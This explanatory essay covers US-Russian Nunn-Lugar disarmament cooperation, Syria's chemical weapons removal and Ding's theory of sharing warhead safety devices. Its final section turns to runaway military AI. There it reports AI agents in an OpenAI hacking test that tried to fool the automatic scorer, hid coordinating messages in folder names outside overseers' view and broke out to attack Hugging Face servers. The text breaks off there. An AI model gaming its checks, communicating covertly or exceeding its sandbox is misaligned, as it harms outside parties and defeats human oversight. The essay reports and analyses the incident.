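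Cato's paper also undermines its own charge by saying that the program had so far done very little, since such a program could not have saved the army much money. Some of the money for destroying missiles probably did free Russian funds, perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the military budget in a bad year. The money for security freed much less. A 2006 Cato Institute study by Rensselaer Lee, a specialist on nuclear smuggling, treated Russia's poorly secured nuclear stocks as a major danger to the United States and found the existing programs inadequate.

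### Megatons to Megawatts

A separate deal, known as Megatons to Megawatts, did more than the Nunn-Lugar program to get rid of bomb material. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from its warheads and sold it to the United States as fuel for nuclear power plants. By its end in 2013, the deal had used up 500 metric tons of this uranium, enough for more than 20,000 simple bombs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also gives the 500-ton figure.

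The sales partly filled the biggest gap in the scorecard. Russia could have kept deactivated warheads in storage, but it could not reuse uranium in weapons once American reactors had burned it. But the deliveries don't prove how many warheads Russia dismantled, because it also had enriched uranium that had never been in a warhead.

Russia received cash, which is easier to divert to other uses than a crane or a fence. But it had to hand over the uranium to get paid, and the United States could resell the fuel to power companies, so the deal did not depend on Congress voting for aid every year. The payments also gave Russia a reason to keep delivering that did not depend on American goodwill or its own treaty promises.

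The deal did not cover plutonium, which has no comparable market. Russia began storing some of its plutonium in the American-built facility at Mayak in 2006, before the two governments had agreed on how the United States could confirm that the material came from warheads.

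## Why did Russia end the partnership?

The umbrella agreement, which had set the legal terms for American work in Russia since 1992, was due to expire in June 2013. In July 2012, the Obama administration opened talks on extending it, with a draft that Richard Lugar called virtually identical to the existing text. On October 10, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Washington knew Russia did not want another extension, according to Collina, in *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain*.

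Russia's decision was less final than it sounded. Lugar had visited Moscow in August and left thinking that officials wanted to amend the program, not end it. Russia's Foreign Ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework", and the State Department's spokeswoman, Victoria Nuland, said the Russians had asked for revisions.

The Russians had long disliked the terms, which protected the United States and its contractors from almost all claims for accidents. A dispute over liability had nearly prevented the renewal in 2006, and Ryabkov said his government had considered leaving then. In December 2010, GAO questioned whether Russia's leaders were committed to nuclear security cooperation. Despite these warnings, the United States offered nearly the same terms for a third extension.

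### The narrower agreement of 2013

Many projects stalled while the two governments talked. They signed a replacement on June 14, 2013, three days before the old agreement expired. It put the remaining work under a 2003 agreement that a group of mostly European countries had used to help Russia with nuclear waste.

Russia got better terms on liability. It could now notify the United States of a claim and start legal proceedings if 90 days of talks failed. It also agreed to finish destroying its missiles and chemical weapons at its own expense. Horner and Collina note in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that the list of agencies carrying out the agreement no longer included Russia's Defense Ministry or its Ministry of Industry and Trade, which had handled chemical weapons. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, stayed on the list, so the U.S. Energy Department could keep securing uranium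 and plutonium.

The White House (2013) called the two countries "long-time partners", and a State Department official described the new arrangement as "more of an equal partnership". Thomas Moore, who had worked for Lugar in the Senate, said the joint effort was always going to end sometime, "and now it has", which was true of the Defense Department's original program.

### The break in December 2014

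Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and that month the State Department suspended the working group through which Rosatom and the Energy Department managed their joint projects. In May, the United States stopped planning the exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories that it had agreed to the previous September. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation* that the United States cut off cooperation in nuclear energy and science as part of its sanctions over Ukraine.

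Russian officials then refused further American help in protecting their largest stocks of weapons-grade material. The two sides recorded the refusal in a three-page agreement on December 16, according to a Boston Globe report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015).

Rosatom denied that cooperation was over. As evidence, it told TASS, Russia's state news agency, that Russia had taken back 2,136 kilograms of highly enriched fuel from research reactors in 14 countries and would take back more. But this work was abroad. Rosatom said only that the Russian government was paying for all the necessary work at its own sites, according to the English text in Energyland's *In 2015 Russia and the USA will continue cooperation* (2015). It blamed Washington for the suspensions and offered to resume work on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit and respect".

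The table combines the terms of the 2013 agreement with the Energy Department's account of what continued after 2014, as reported in *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (Reif, 2015).

| Work | After June 2013 | After December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles and chemical weapons | Russia continued alone | Russia continued alone |
| Projects with Russia's Defense Ministry | Ended | Ended |
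| Securing uranium and plutonium at Rosatom sites | Continued | Ended, with upgrades unfinished at eight sites |
| Security at sites outside Rosatom | Continued | Some continued |
| Converting research reactors to safer fuel | Continued | Support for six pilot reactors only, then technical exchanges |
| Returning enriched uranium to Russia from other countries | Continued | Continued |

Many of the Rosatom projects had been due to run until 2018, so the break cost about three years of planned work.

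### The limits Congress set

On December 16, the same day as the signing in Moscow, President Obama signed a spending bill that withheld the $92.3 million the Energy Department wanted for nuclear security in Russia. The department still had about $100 million unspent that it could use there if Moscow agreed (Reif, 2015, *Hill Withholds Funds for Work in Russia*). Congress had voted before the Moscow signing, though Moscow had been signaling for months that it might stop.

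The annual defense law, which Obama signed three days later, barred the Nunn-Lugar program from spending money in Russia after fiscal 2015 unless a new law specifically allowed it. The report accompanying the bill called the old way of working "no longer necessary and no longer sustainable". The ban is still in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers war and national defense.

Congress also largely barred the Energy Department from starting new work in Russia, and renewed the ban every year up to 2020. At first the energy secretary could waive the ban by telling Congress that doing so served national security and then waiting fifteen days. From fiscal 2017, a waiver required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the secretaries of defense and state. When GAO reviewed the remaining cooperation in 2020, no energy secretary had used either version of the waiver. The new rules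 were stricter than the conditions Congress had repealed in 2007.

### Which reasons hold up

Ryabkov's first reason was that Russia's "financial capabilities are now substantially bigger" than when the program began. Russia did have more money, which made it easier to refuse the aid, but that doesn't explain why it wanted to. Russia later finished destroying its chemical weapons without American help. But a Defense Ministry source told the newspaper Kommersant that the state arms program had no money to replace the American aid, and the Belfer Center relayed the source's estimate that Russia would need $300 million to $400 million a year. Russia also kept accepting American money for Rosatom's sites for another eighteen months.

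Russia's resentment of the terms explains more. Russian officials had complained about them for years before the refusal, and Russia signed when the United States gave way on liability. *Nuclear Disarmament Program's End Draws Near* (von Twickel, 2012) reports that Ryabkov said he wanted "peer-to-peer collaboration". The umbrella agreement was hard to describe as that, because it gave inspection rights to only one side.

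American officials told Kommersant that the Russians had also stressed the need to guard state secrets. Alexander Khramchikhin, a Russian military analyst, dismissed this, telling von Twickel that "real secrets are divulged only by treason or stupidity". But it was the Defense Ministry, always the most reluctant to admit visitors, that left in 2013. It had some reason to worry, since American analysts had used the plutonium cleanup in Kazakhstan to improve their satellite intelligence. Paul Walker, a former congressional staffer who worked on chemical weapons destruction, thought Russia had decided that the "meager funds" did not justify foreign intrusion at its most sensitive military sites. This seems the best short account of the 2013 decision, because it explains why some work ended and some continued.

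Outsiders attributed the decision more to Vladimir Putin's politics. Russia had closed the US Agency for International Development's office on October 1, 2012, and in the week of Ryabkov's statement it told UNICEF to end its programs by the end of the year. In both cases it argued that it should now give aid rather than receive it. Ryabkov denied any connection with Nunn-Lugar, but the timing makes that hard to believe. Putin was also angry about American plans for missile defense in Europe.

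Crimea and the sanctions explain most of what happened in 2014, but not the refusal in 2012, which came well over a year before them. GAO describes Russia's decision in December 2014 as a response to the sanctions. Bunn told PRI (2015) that during the Ukraine crisis it was "no longer politically sustainable in Russia" to say that Russia was weak and needed American help with its nuclear material. He also thought both governments had been wrong to cut off cooperation. The aid would probably have ended within a few years anyway, as both countries had planned, but without the conflict over Ukraine, American experts might have kept visiting the sites afterward.

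### Russian sites without American visitors

The Energy Department had been working at 25 Russian sites, seven of them in the nuclear weapons complex. When cooperation ended, about 90 percent of the planned projects were complete at one site, but far less of the work was done at others. At another site, workers had not finished installing several kilometers of modern fence, guard towers and sensors. The Russians said they would complete the job, but the Americans had no way to check whether they did. Russia also ended cooperation before signing contracts for a $1 million project to move a guard building closer to what it protected and a $300,000 update of alarm software.

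The last inspections, mostly from 2012 to 2014, showed progress. American teams rated each site on seven things it needed to keep its security working, such as training, maintenance and testing. Since GAO's previous review in 2010, the number of high ratings had risen by about half and the number of low ones had fallen by about half. But many sites still had low scores, and some of the earliest cameras and monitors were already obsolete.

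Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's top arms control official, told Roll Call in *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) that someone has to maintain the fences and check that the cameras still work. Nobody outside Russia can say whether anyone has done so. The people GAO interviewed agreed that Russian regulations had improved, partly through work with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator that continued after 2014, but they did not know whether the sites followed them. They disagreed about whether Russia was spending enough. The Russian government refused to let GAO interview its officials.

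The outside experts worried most about theft by employees, such as the one at Podolsk in 1992. They thought Russian managers were more likely to pay for protection against intruders than for the careful accounting that would catch an insider. One expert said the security services had tightened their control of the closed cities, which may have reduced this danger for a time. But the same expert said that relying on guards could lead managers to neglect their inventories.

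Nunn's nonprofit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, published the most recent assessment, the *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), in September. The index finds a "dramatic deterioration" in nuclear security in both the United States and Russia. Between them, the two countries have 79 percent of all the nuclear material suitable for weapons. Russia's score fell mainly because it had suspended international cooperation and was producing more of this material. Those are good reasons for concern, but they are not evidence that physical security at nuclear sites has lapsed.

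### Albania, Libya and Syria

By the time Russia closed its sites, the program had worked on chemical weapons elsewhere. Its first job outside the former Soviet Union was in Albania, where it paid to destroy a small stock left over from the communist period. It later helped Libya destroy mustard gas. Both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons, so the program met few of the access problems it had faced in Russia.

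Syria was far more difficult because it was in a civil war and its government was a Russian ally. On August 21, 2013, a nerve gas attack hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared to strike it. On September 9, Secretary of State John Kerry suggested that Syria might avoid an attack by giving up its chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment reported that this at first looked like a slip of the tongue, and Kerry's government quickly backed away from it. But Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea, and on September 14 the two countries agreed on a plan.

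The United States and Russia were already on bad terms. The old umbrella agreement had lapsed in June, and Obama had canceled a summit with Putin in August. Hanna Notte, who interviewed officials on both sides, concludes that the threat of force against Syria mattered most. One Russian diplomat told her that the Syrian government "had a gun to its head". The threat was weaker than it looked, because Obama had asked Congress to approve a strike and seemed likely to lose the vote, but Syria and Russia could not count on him losing.

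Each side also had something to gain. Russia could protect its ally from American missiles and appear as an equal in a major negotiation, and it hoped the deal would help planned peace talks. The United States had no good military alternative. The Pentagon had estimated in 2012 that seizing the weapons might take 75,000 troops, and airstrikes could not reliably destroy them.

The two governments could move fast because they had prepared. Philipp Bleek and Nicholas Kramer write that the Pentagon had spent the year before Ghouta working out how to remove and destroy the stockpile. American and Russian officials had also drawn up a shared planning document, the "universal matrix", which the September agreement made the basis for the work. Notte adds that officials remembered working together under Nunn-Lugar and that some senior officials got on well. The two governments agreed quickly on most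 points but argued over the timetable, what the UN could do if Syria cheated, and whether Syria could turn its production plants into aircraft hangars.

Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemical agents and related materials. Russia sent more than 130 armored trucks and personnel carriers, along with tents and field kitchens, to help move the chemicals out. The United States paid most of the cost and sent a ship, the Cape Ray, to neutralize the most dangerous chemicals at sea. NATO and Russia had discussed escorting the ship together. NATO dropped the idea after Russia annexed Crimea, but the removal continued.

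American and Russian officials probably found it easier to cooperate on removing Syria's chemical weapons because neither country owned them. They could plan the operation in detail without opening any of their own military sites, and once the chemicals had left Syria, nobody had to keep inspecting the depots they came from.

UN-appointed investigators later found that Syrian government forces were still using poison gas after the agreement, though on a much smaller scale. Russia then refused to support penalties, although the 2013 deal had promised joint action against violators, according to The Century Foundation. Russia and the United States had cooperated well on removing the declared stockpile, which spared Syria an attack, but punishing Syria would have hurt Russia's ally and brought Russia nothing.

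### The program in 2026

The Nunn-Lugar program still exists, with its own category in the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027. It no longer works in Russia, and much of its work is now on biological threats. Its rules still reflect the failed rocket fuel plant, which never got its land. The Pentagon normally may not commit more than 40 percent of a new construction project's cost until it has the permits to begin building. The law also provides for work in China, but only in six-month installments. Before each one, the Pentagon must report on whether China has taken steps to arrest Li Fangwei, whom US prosecutors indicted in New York in 2014 and whom the law links to weapons proliferation.

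An operation in Guatemala is an example of the smaller jobs American agencies do today. In May 2026 a team from the Los Alamos laboratory removed radioactive cobalt-60 from a disused American cancer-treatment machine, according to an August announcement by NNSA (2026), the nuclear security agency within the Energy Department. A terrorist could have used the cobalt in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radiation without a nuclear explosion. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which published the Nunn-Lugar scorecard, transported the cobalt to the United States. NNSA did not mention the Nunn-Lugar program, so the money may have come from another budget.

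Relations with Russia have become much worse since 2014. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement under which each country was to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. Hecker (2016), the former Los Alamos director who had helped start the cleanup at Degelen, wrote that before nuclear cooperation could resume, Putin wanted NATO to reduce its forces in its newer member states and the United States to compensate Russia for sanctions. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russia formally left the agreement in 2025.

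New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Both governments have said they are open to a new deal, but neither had taken concrete steps toward one by May, according to *Arms control, risk reduction, and the art of the possible* (Kennedy, 2026).

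## When do states help a rival control its weapons?

The Nunn-Lugar program protected Russian warheads almost entirely from the outside, with equipment such as armored blankets and fences that work the same way whatever is inside the warhead. But some of the best protection against an accident or an unauthorized launch is built into the weapon itself, and the United States has been much less willing to share that technology.

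In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain when states help rivals control their weapons. The United States has helped some nuclear powers and refused others. Ding finds this puzzling because an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion in one country would endanger the others, so a state with good safety devices should want its rivals to have them too.

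The usual explanation is that a state helps if the benefit of a safer rival outweighs the political damage of helping and the risk of improving the rival's weapons. Ding thinks this leaves out the technology. A government can share a simple device by describing it, because the rival's engineers can then build their own. Making a complex device work takes tacit knowledge, which engineers learn from one another and can't fully write down. The work also brings them close to the secrets of the weapon's design. Ding argues that states can share such devices only where their engineers already work together and have come to trust each other, because otherwise they can't pass on the know-how without fear of giving away those secrets.

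He tests this on four cases.

| Recipient | Years | What it wanted or needed | Ties between weapons engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | None | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex safety devices, including locks | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex safety devices, including locks | Very few | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Safer and more secure warheads | Extensive | Shared |

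### The Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons in NATO countries, where allied troops might otherwise have been able to use them. The first American versions were little more than combination locks. Engineers bury modern ones deep inside the weapon, where a thief would have trouble bypassing them, and design them to disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

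American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks as well. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American safeguards in a speech at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Ding counts the early locks as a basic technology, which the United States could share even though the two countries' engineers had no contact at the time. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), collects interviews with scientists and officials from both sides. In it, Evgeny Avrorin, a scientist at the Russian weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk, recalled that before the two countries' laboratories began to cooperate, their work was "aimed against each other".

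The United States gave up almost nothing by describing the locks, so the usual explanation fits this case as well as Ding's does. It is also unclear how much the description helped. The Soviet Union did put locks on its weapons, but its government was so determined to keep control in Moscow that it might have done so anyway.

### How American and Russian scientists came to discuss warheads

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked closely together in 1988, when each country let the other measure one of its underground nuclear tests. To find the size of the explosion, they buried a cable near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. The Soviet scientists worried that the cable would also pick up an electromagnetic signal that revealed something about the bomb, but at first they couldn't explain this without revealing the secret themselves. The solution was to filter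 out the high-frequency part of the signal, which nobody needed for the measurement. The Soviet weapons scientist Evgeny Avrorin thought these tests decided everything that followed, because the two sides came to trust each other and learned to work close to secret subjects.

The Nunn-Lugar program brought many more of these people together. In November 1991 Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister for atomic energy, asked in Washington for help keeping weapons safe and secure, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The following May, engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, showed Russian visitors an armored blanket that had stopped a bullet, as pictured in CNS's *Nuclear Weapons*.

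Blankets, railcars and fences required much less trust than a device inside a weapon would have. The Russians could judge a blanket for themselves, and the Americans didn't need to know anything about the warhead it would cover. Some of the equipment did involve sensitive information, though. To design a container for the plutonium parts of Russian warheads, the Americans had to discuss the parts' size and heat output with the Russians. Jerry Freedman of Sandia called these "delicate issues", and said Rady Ilkaev, the Russian in charge, sorted them out quickly.

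In December 1992 a Russian team came to Los Alamos to discuss a plutonium store. The team also asked to talk separately about dismantling warheads, because it expected problems that could slow the work. Paul White of Los Alamos passed the request to Washington. While the government considered its answer, the laboratories went ahead with permission to hold joint seminars. Sandia set aside $1 million from its own weapons budget for the work with Russia.

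In July 1993 six American specialists met about 30 Russians in Ekaterinburg. By the end of September, American and Russian laboratories had 40 joint projects under way, worth $500,000 in all, and the Americans had met several hundred Russian nuclear specialists. At about $12,500 each, the projects can't have changed much in the Russian arsenal, but they let both governments see whether their scientists could talk to each other without revealing secrets.

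Formal negotiations began in February 1994 and took three short rounds. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement that December. White attributes the speed to the trust the scientists had already built, which is what Ding's theory predicts. Ilkaev also credits the two countries' leaders, whose approval removed most of the bureaucratic obstacles.

### How they avoided giving away designs

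Olga Vorontsova, who worked at the Russian laboratory in Sarov, described three categories of information. Some could be shared with anyone, some only with American and Russian specialists, and some with nobody outside Russia. The exchange mostly involved the second category. The laboratories' joint work in basic science had stricter rules, according to CNS (2023). Topics had to be unclassified, benefit both countries and have no direct applications to warheads. When Arkady Brish, a veteran Russian weapons designer, went to lecture at Sandia, his minister told him to explain general approaches and leave out the details.

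The work went fastest on the least sensitive subject, storing and transporting warheads. German Smirnov, who helped lead the group working on it, said the low sensitivity explained the group's quick progress. The group delivered railcars, tools and instruments for emergency teams. The scientists held only one workshop on how to dismantle warheads safely, in Sarov in June 2000, more than seven years after the Russians first raised the subject at Los Alamos.

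That workshop was valuable, though. Specialists from the Livermore laboratory explained how they used a solvent to remove explosives stuck to other parts of a warhead. The Russians replied that the United States "has given us a gift". They could use the technique without showing or describing their own weapons to the Americans.

The differences within this one program may be the best evidence for Ding's argument. The same two governments, with the same relations, worked on both railcars and dismantling, yet one effort moved much faster than the other. But the risks also grew as the work got closer to the weapon, so the usual explanation could account for the difference too.

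Another project avoided the problem of foreign electronics near a warhead. Russian institutes and Sandia each designed a system for monitoring a warhead in its container, then tested the other's. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes a test site that a Moscow institute set up with Sandia's support to try out such equipment. The Russian Defense Ministry later began introducing some of the technology at its own facilities, so the Americans had helped improve the security of stored weapons without supplying the final system.

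### Why the exchange ended

Ding's case runs to 2007, but the agreement lapsed in 2005, and participants finished the last projects by 2009. Several Americans at the CNS roundtable thought their own side had tried to do too much under the agreement. After 2000 Washington put in more money, brought in laboratories that did not design weapons, and added new aims, such as ways to verify that Russia was dismantling warheads. Verification required much more specific information than discussing safety did. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk said the Russian authorities turned down some of these ideas, and that in 2003 officials told his laboratory not to sign new contracts.

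In 2006 the United States proposed additional documents on liability and intellectual property, and the two sides argued over them for a long time. By 2008 Russia wanted to start again with a separate agreement on basic science. Close ties between the scientists had helped create the exchange but could not keep it going when their governments disagreed.

Vorontsova concluded that the program showed sensitive cooperation was possible "in the absence of political friendship". That seems generous, because the two governments signed the agreement in 1994, when they were getting on better than at almost any other time, and it lapsed as relations cooled.

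### China, 1990 to 1999

China had asked for help with locks before Ding's case begins. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, had pushed for the first American locks after seeing how lightly guarded some nuclear weapons were at NATO bases. In 1982 he became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He brought home a Chinese request for the lock technology, according to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). The Energy Department refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

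This was a weak legal argument. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, but it counts China as a nuclear weapon state because China tested a bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The request also suggests that McNaughton's kind of help had limits, since Chinese specialists still wanted more even though anyone in China could have read about American locks by then.

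Contact between the weapons laboratories grew over the next decade. Hecker, who then ran Los Alamos, visited China twice in 1994. According to his revised account (CNS 2026), he and his colleagues were worried because Chinese engineers had designed their weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in a weapon's explosive might set off a nuclear explosion.

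The Chinese scientists said they were particularly interested in weapon safety. Hecker also wanted to work on the safety of nuclear materials and weapons, but to begin with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust. The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and the Energy Department told its laboratories to coordinate every contact with the Chinese through a committee from six government bodies. Many officials worried about Chinese espionage and about China's links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea. The program held five major workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 it held a week-long demonstration in Beijing of how to protect and account for nuclear material.

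In 1999 a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that Chinese spies had obtained classified information, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also thought contacts between American and Chinese laboratories might help with weapon safety, and urged a separate assessment of them. Congress ignored that advice. American agencies strongly discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

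Ding argues that the United States withheld complex devices from China because the ties between the two countries' engineers were too weak to support sharing them. Those ties were certainly weaker than the ties with Russia, but Hecker's CNS account suggests that they were weak largely because Washington kept them that way. He writes that Los Alamos lost its close contacts with Chinese weapons scientists because it had to stay within approved topics.

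### Pakistan and the fear of a kill switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States badly wanted to keep those weapons away from terrorists, and Pakistan was an important partner in the war in Afghanistan. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan protect its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and training. Officials considered sharing permissive action links but decided the law did not allow it.

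The case supports Ding's argument, because the usual explanation predicts more help when the danger looks so great. Pakistan accepted equipment that stayed outside its weapons, as Russia had under Nunn-Lugar. But the legal problem was more serious than with China. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested too late to count as a nuclear weapon state under it, so help with its warheads could break American promises to other countries.

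The same newspaper report said Pakistani officials feared that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. No public evidence suggests that the United States planned this, but the fear was reasonable. A nuclear deterrent is useful only if it works in a crisis, and a recipient can't easily prove that a foreign circuit has no extra function. Even with a device without a kill switch, the supplier would know how it worked and might know how to defeat it.

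The recipient also has to worry about spying. An engineer who fits a lock needs to know something about the circuit that arms the weapon, and a visitor who inspects a storage site learns where it is. In June 1990 China let five Americans visit Lop Nur and several institutes in its weapons program, although it knew that three of them were connected with intelligence analysis. The Russians who filtered the cable signal in 1988 faced the same problem.

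The safest way to address both fears is for the recipient to build its own device. The supplier can explain the principle, and each side can test equipment that has never been near a weapon, as Sandia and the Moscow institute did. This suited Russia, which had excellent weapons engineers. A less experienced country would gain more from a finished device but would be less able to check it for hidden functions.

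### How strong is Ding's case?

The United States is the donor in all four of Ding's cases. Under his theory, the Soviet Union could learn about a simple lock without ties between engineers. His claim about complex devices therefore depends on the other three cases, which are one success, in Russia, and two refusals.

Political relations could explain the same three results. The United States was helping Russia with almost everything in the early 1990s. Its relations with China were poor after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it imposed sanctions on Pakistan after the 1998 tests. Better relations also made it easier for engineers to meet, so the effect of their contacts is hard to separate from the effect of politics. Pakistan after 2001 is the best test, because relations improved sharply and it still did not get the locks, but the legal obstacle could also explain that.

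Russia also differed from the other two in being roughly the United States' equal in weapons design. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had conducted about 45. Vorontsova said early contacts had reassured her laboratory that neither side had a critical advantage in its designs. Hecker makes the same comparison and says China would have had more to learn. Sharing with an equal is less risky for the donor, since an equal has less to gain from any secrets that leak.

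The theory also needs a way to measure the strength of ties before anyone knows whether a transfer succeeded. Otherwise every refusal can be blamed on weak ties. It was fairly clear in advance that the United States had stronger ties with Russia than with China. American scientists had measured a nuclear test with the Soviets, and had met hundreds of Russian specialists before formal talks on warheads began. But most of those meetings took place in less than two years, so a lack of ties need not last if both governments want to build them.

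Russia may have been a second donor, which would help settle the question. Russian and Chinese weapons scientists began working together in 1992, and in 2020 the head of China's weapons laboratory still wrote of their long cooperation and deep friendship. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links. If it did, the help came soon after the scientists began working together, which would suggest that political will can make up for a short acquaintance. But this was a guess, and little about the cooperation is public.

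Ding's argument explains how states share complex devices better than it explains why they decide to. Working ties between engineers seem necessary for such sharing, but governments still decided whether the engineers could meet and what they could discuss. American contacts with China after 1999 support this reading.

### China since 1999

In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. But Qian Shaojun, the general responsible for nuclear weapons research, first required a letter from Washington stating that the earlier exchanges had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, favored resuming the exchanges. He could get the Bush administration to agree that they had been legal but, because of the Cox Report, not that they had been beneficial. Qian wouldn't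 drop the requirement, because the report had led many people in China to believe that the country's weapons scientists owed their success to theft.

The two laboratories also wanted different things. According to Hu, only about 100 of his laboratory's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material or on related subjects. It was much more interested in basic science that would help it maintain weapons without testing them. Lev Ryabev, a senior Russian official, had said of the Russian exchange that there would be suspicion if only one side benefited.

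Cooperation with China's civilian institutes continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security training center near Beijing, which opened in March 2016. By then Stanford was running an unofficial program with Chinese nuclear experts, including people from the weapons laboratory. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, explain that the participants largely avoided the problem of sensitive technology by working on threats, such as how terrorists might use a dirty bomb, and on what a security system would need to do. China could already build whatever equipment it wanted. The program stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic.

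In his CNS account, Hecker credits all this work with greatly improving security at every Chinese nuclear site. He can't know that, since he says elsewhere in it that he isn't sure how much of the work the weapons complex adopted, because Americans lost direct contact with the complex after the Cox Report. He also started the laboratory program, so he has good reason to think well of it. But the United States clearly lost one of its few sources of information about Chinese weapons work when the exchanges ended, and Hecker makes a good case that ending them did little to slow China, which now has perhaps 600 warheads and modern laboratories to maintain them.

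Hecker describes the two countries' military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent". Simon Thorpe of NTI, Nunn's nonprofit, writes that official channels are down. American and Chinese experts still meet unofficially. On July 28 and 29, 2026, they met at the center near Beijing for a dialogue held several times since 2018. NTI (2026), which organized it with two Chinese bodies, reports that they discussed AI in nuclear security, protecting new types of reactor, and ways to discourage attacks on civilian nuclear sites. None of the listed topics concerned warhead safety.

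## How does runaway military AI differ from a poorly guarded arsenal?

A Soviet warhead stayed in its bunker until somebody moved it, so better guards and fences made it safer. A runaway military AI is a system that keeps acting against the intentions of the state that owns it and that the state cannot reliably stop. It would start in the state's own data centers but might spread by itself to rented or hacked computers elsewhere.

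Specialists usually discuss runaway military AI under the wider heading of "loss of control", which the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* calls hypothetical. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, notes that the phrase appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and an EU code of practice, although policymakers have no shared understanding of what it means. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, requires only that the system operate outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. In a crisis, a government that followed Vermeer would admit to a problem early, while one that used the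 stricter definition could wait until its own efforts to regain control had failed.

No case of a military AI escaping control seems to be publicly known, though a government would have strong reasons to hide one. The US Army is working on the kind of system that could escape. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a planned platform for AI agents, programs that carry out a task without a person directing each step. The agents would move through an adversary's computer networks on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling or deleting them. The documents contain no sign that such agents have escaped anyone's control.

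Another episode was dangerous but not a runaway. In the spring of 2026, a US military analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces were preparing to board when officials looked into the intelligence report and found that AI had helped write it, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation. The chatbot did nothing after it answered, and the danger came from people believing the answer.

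### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest evidence comes from civilian AI. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards and put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. The developers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the programs that agents had to break into could not be hacked in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

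METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents wrote messages in folder names in a software store that OpenAI let them use, and between July 8 and July 13 they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

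OpenAI reported that its agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from one foothold to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

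OpenAI could stop its agents but was slow to realize that it needed to:

- **June 27:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on call advised that the test could continue.
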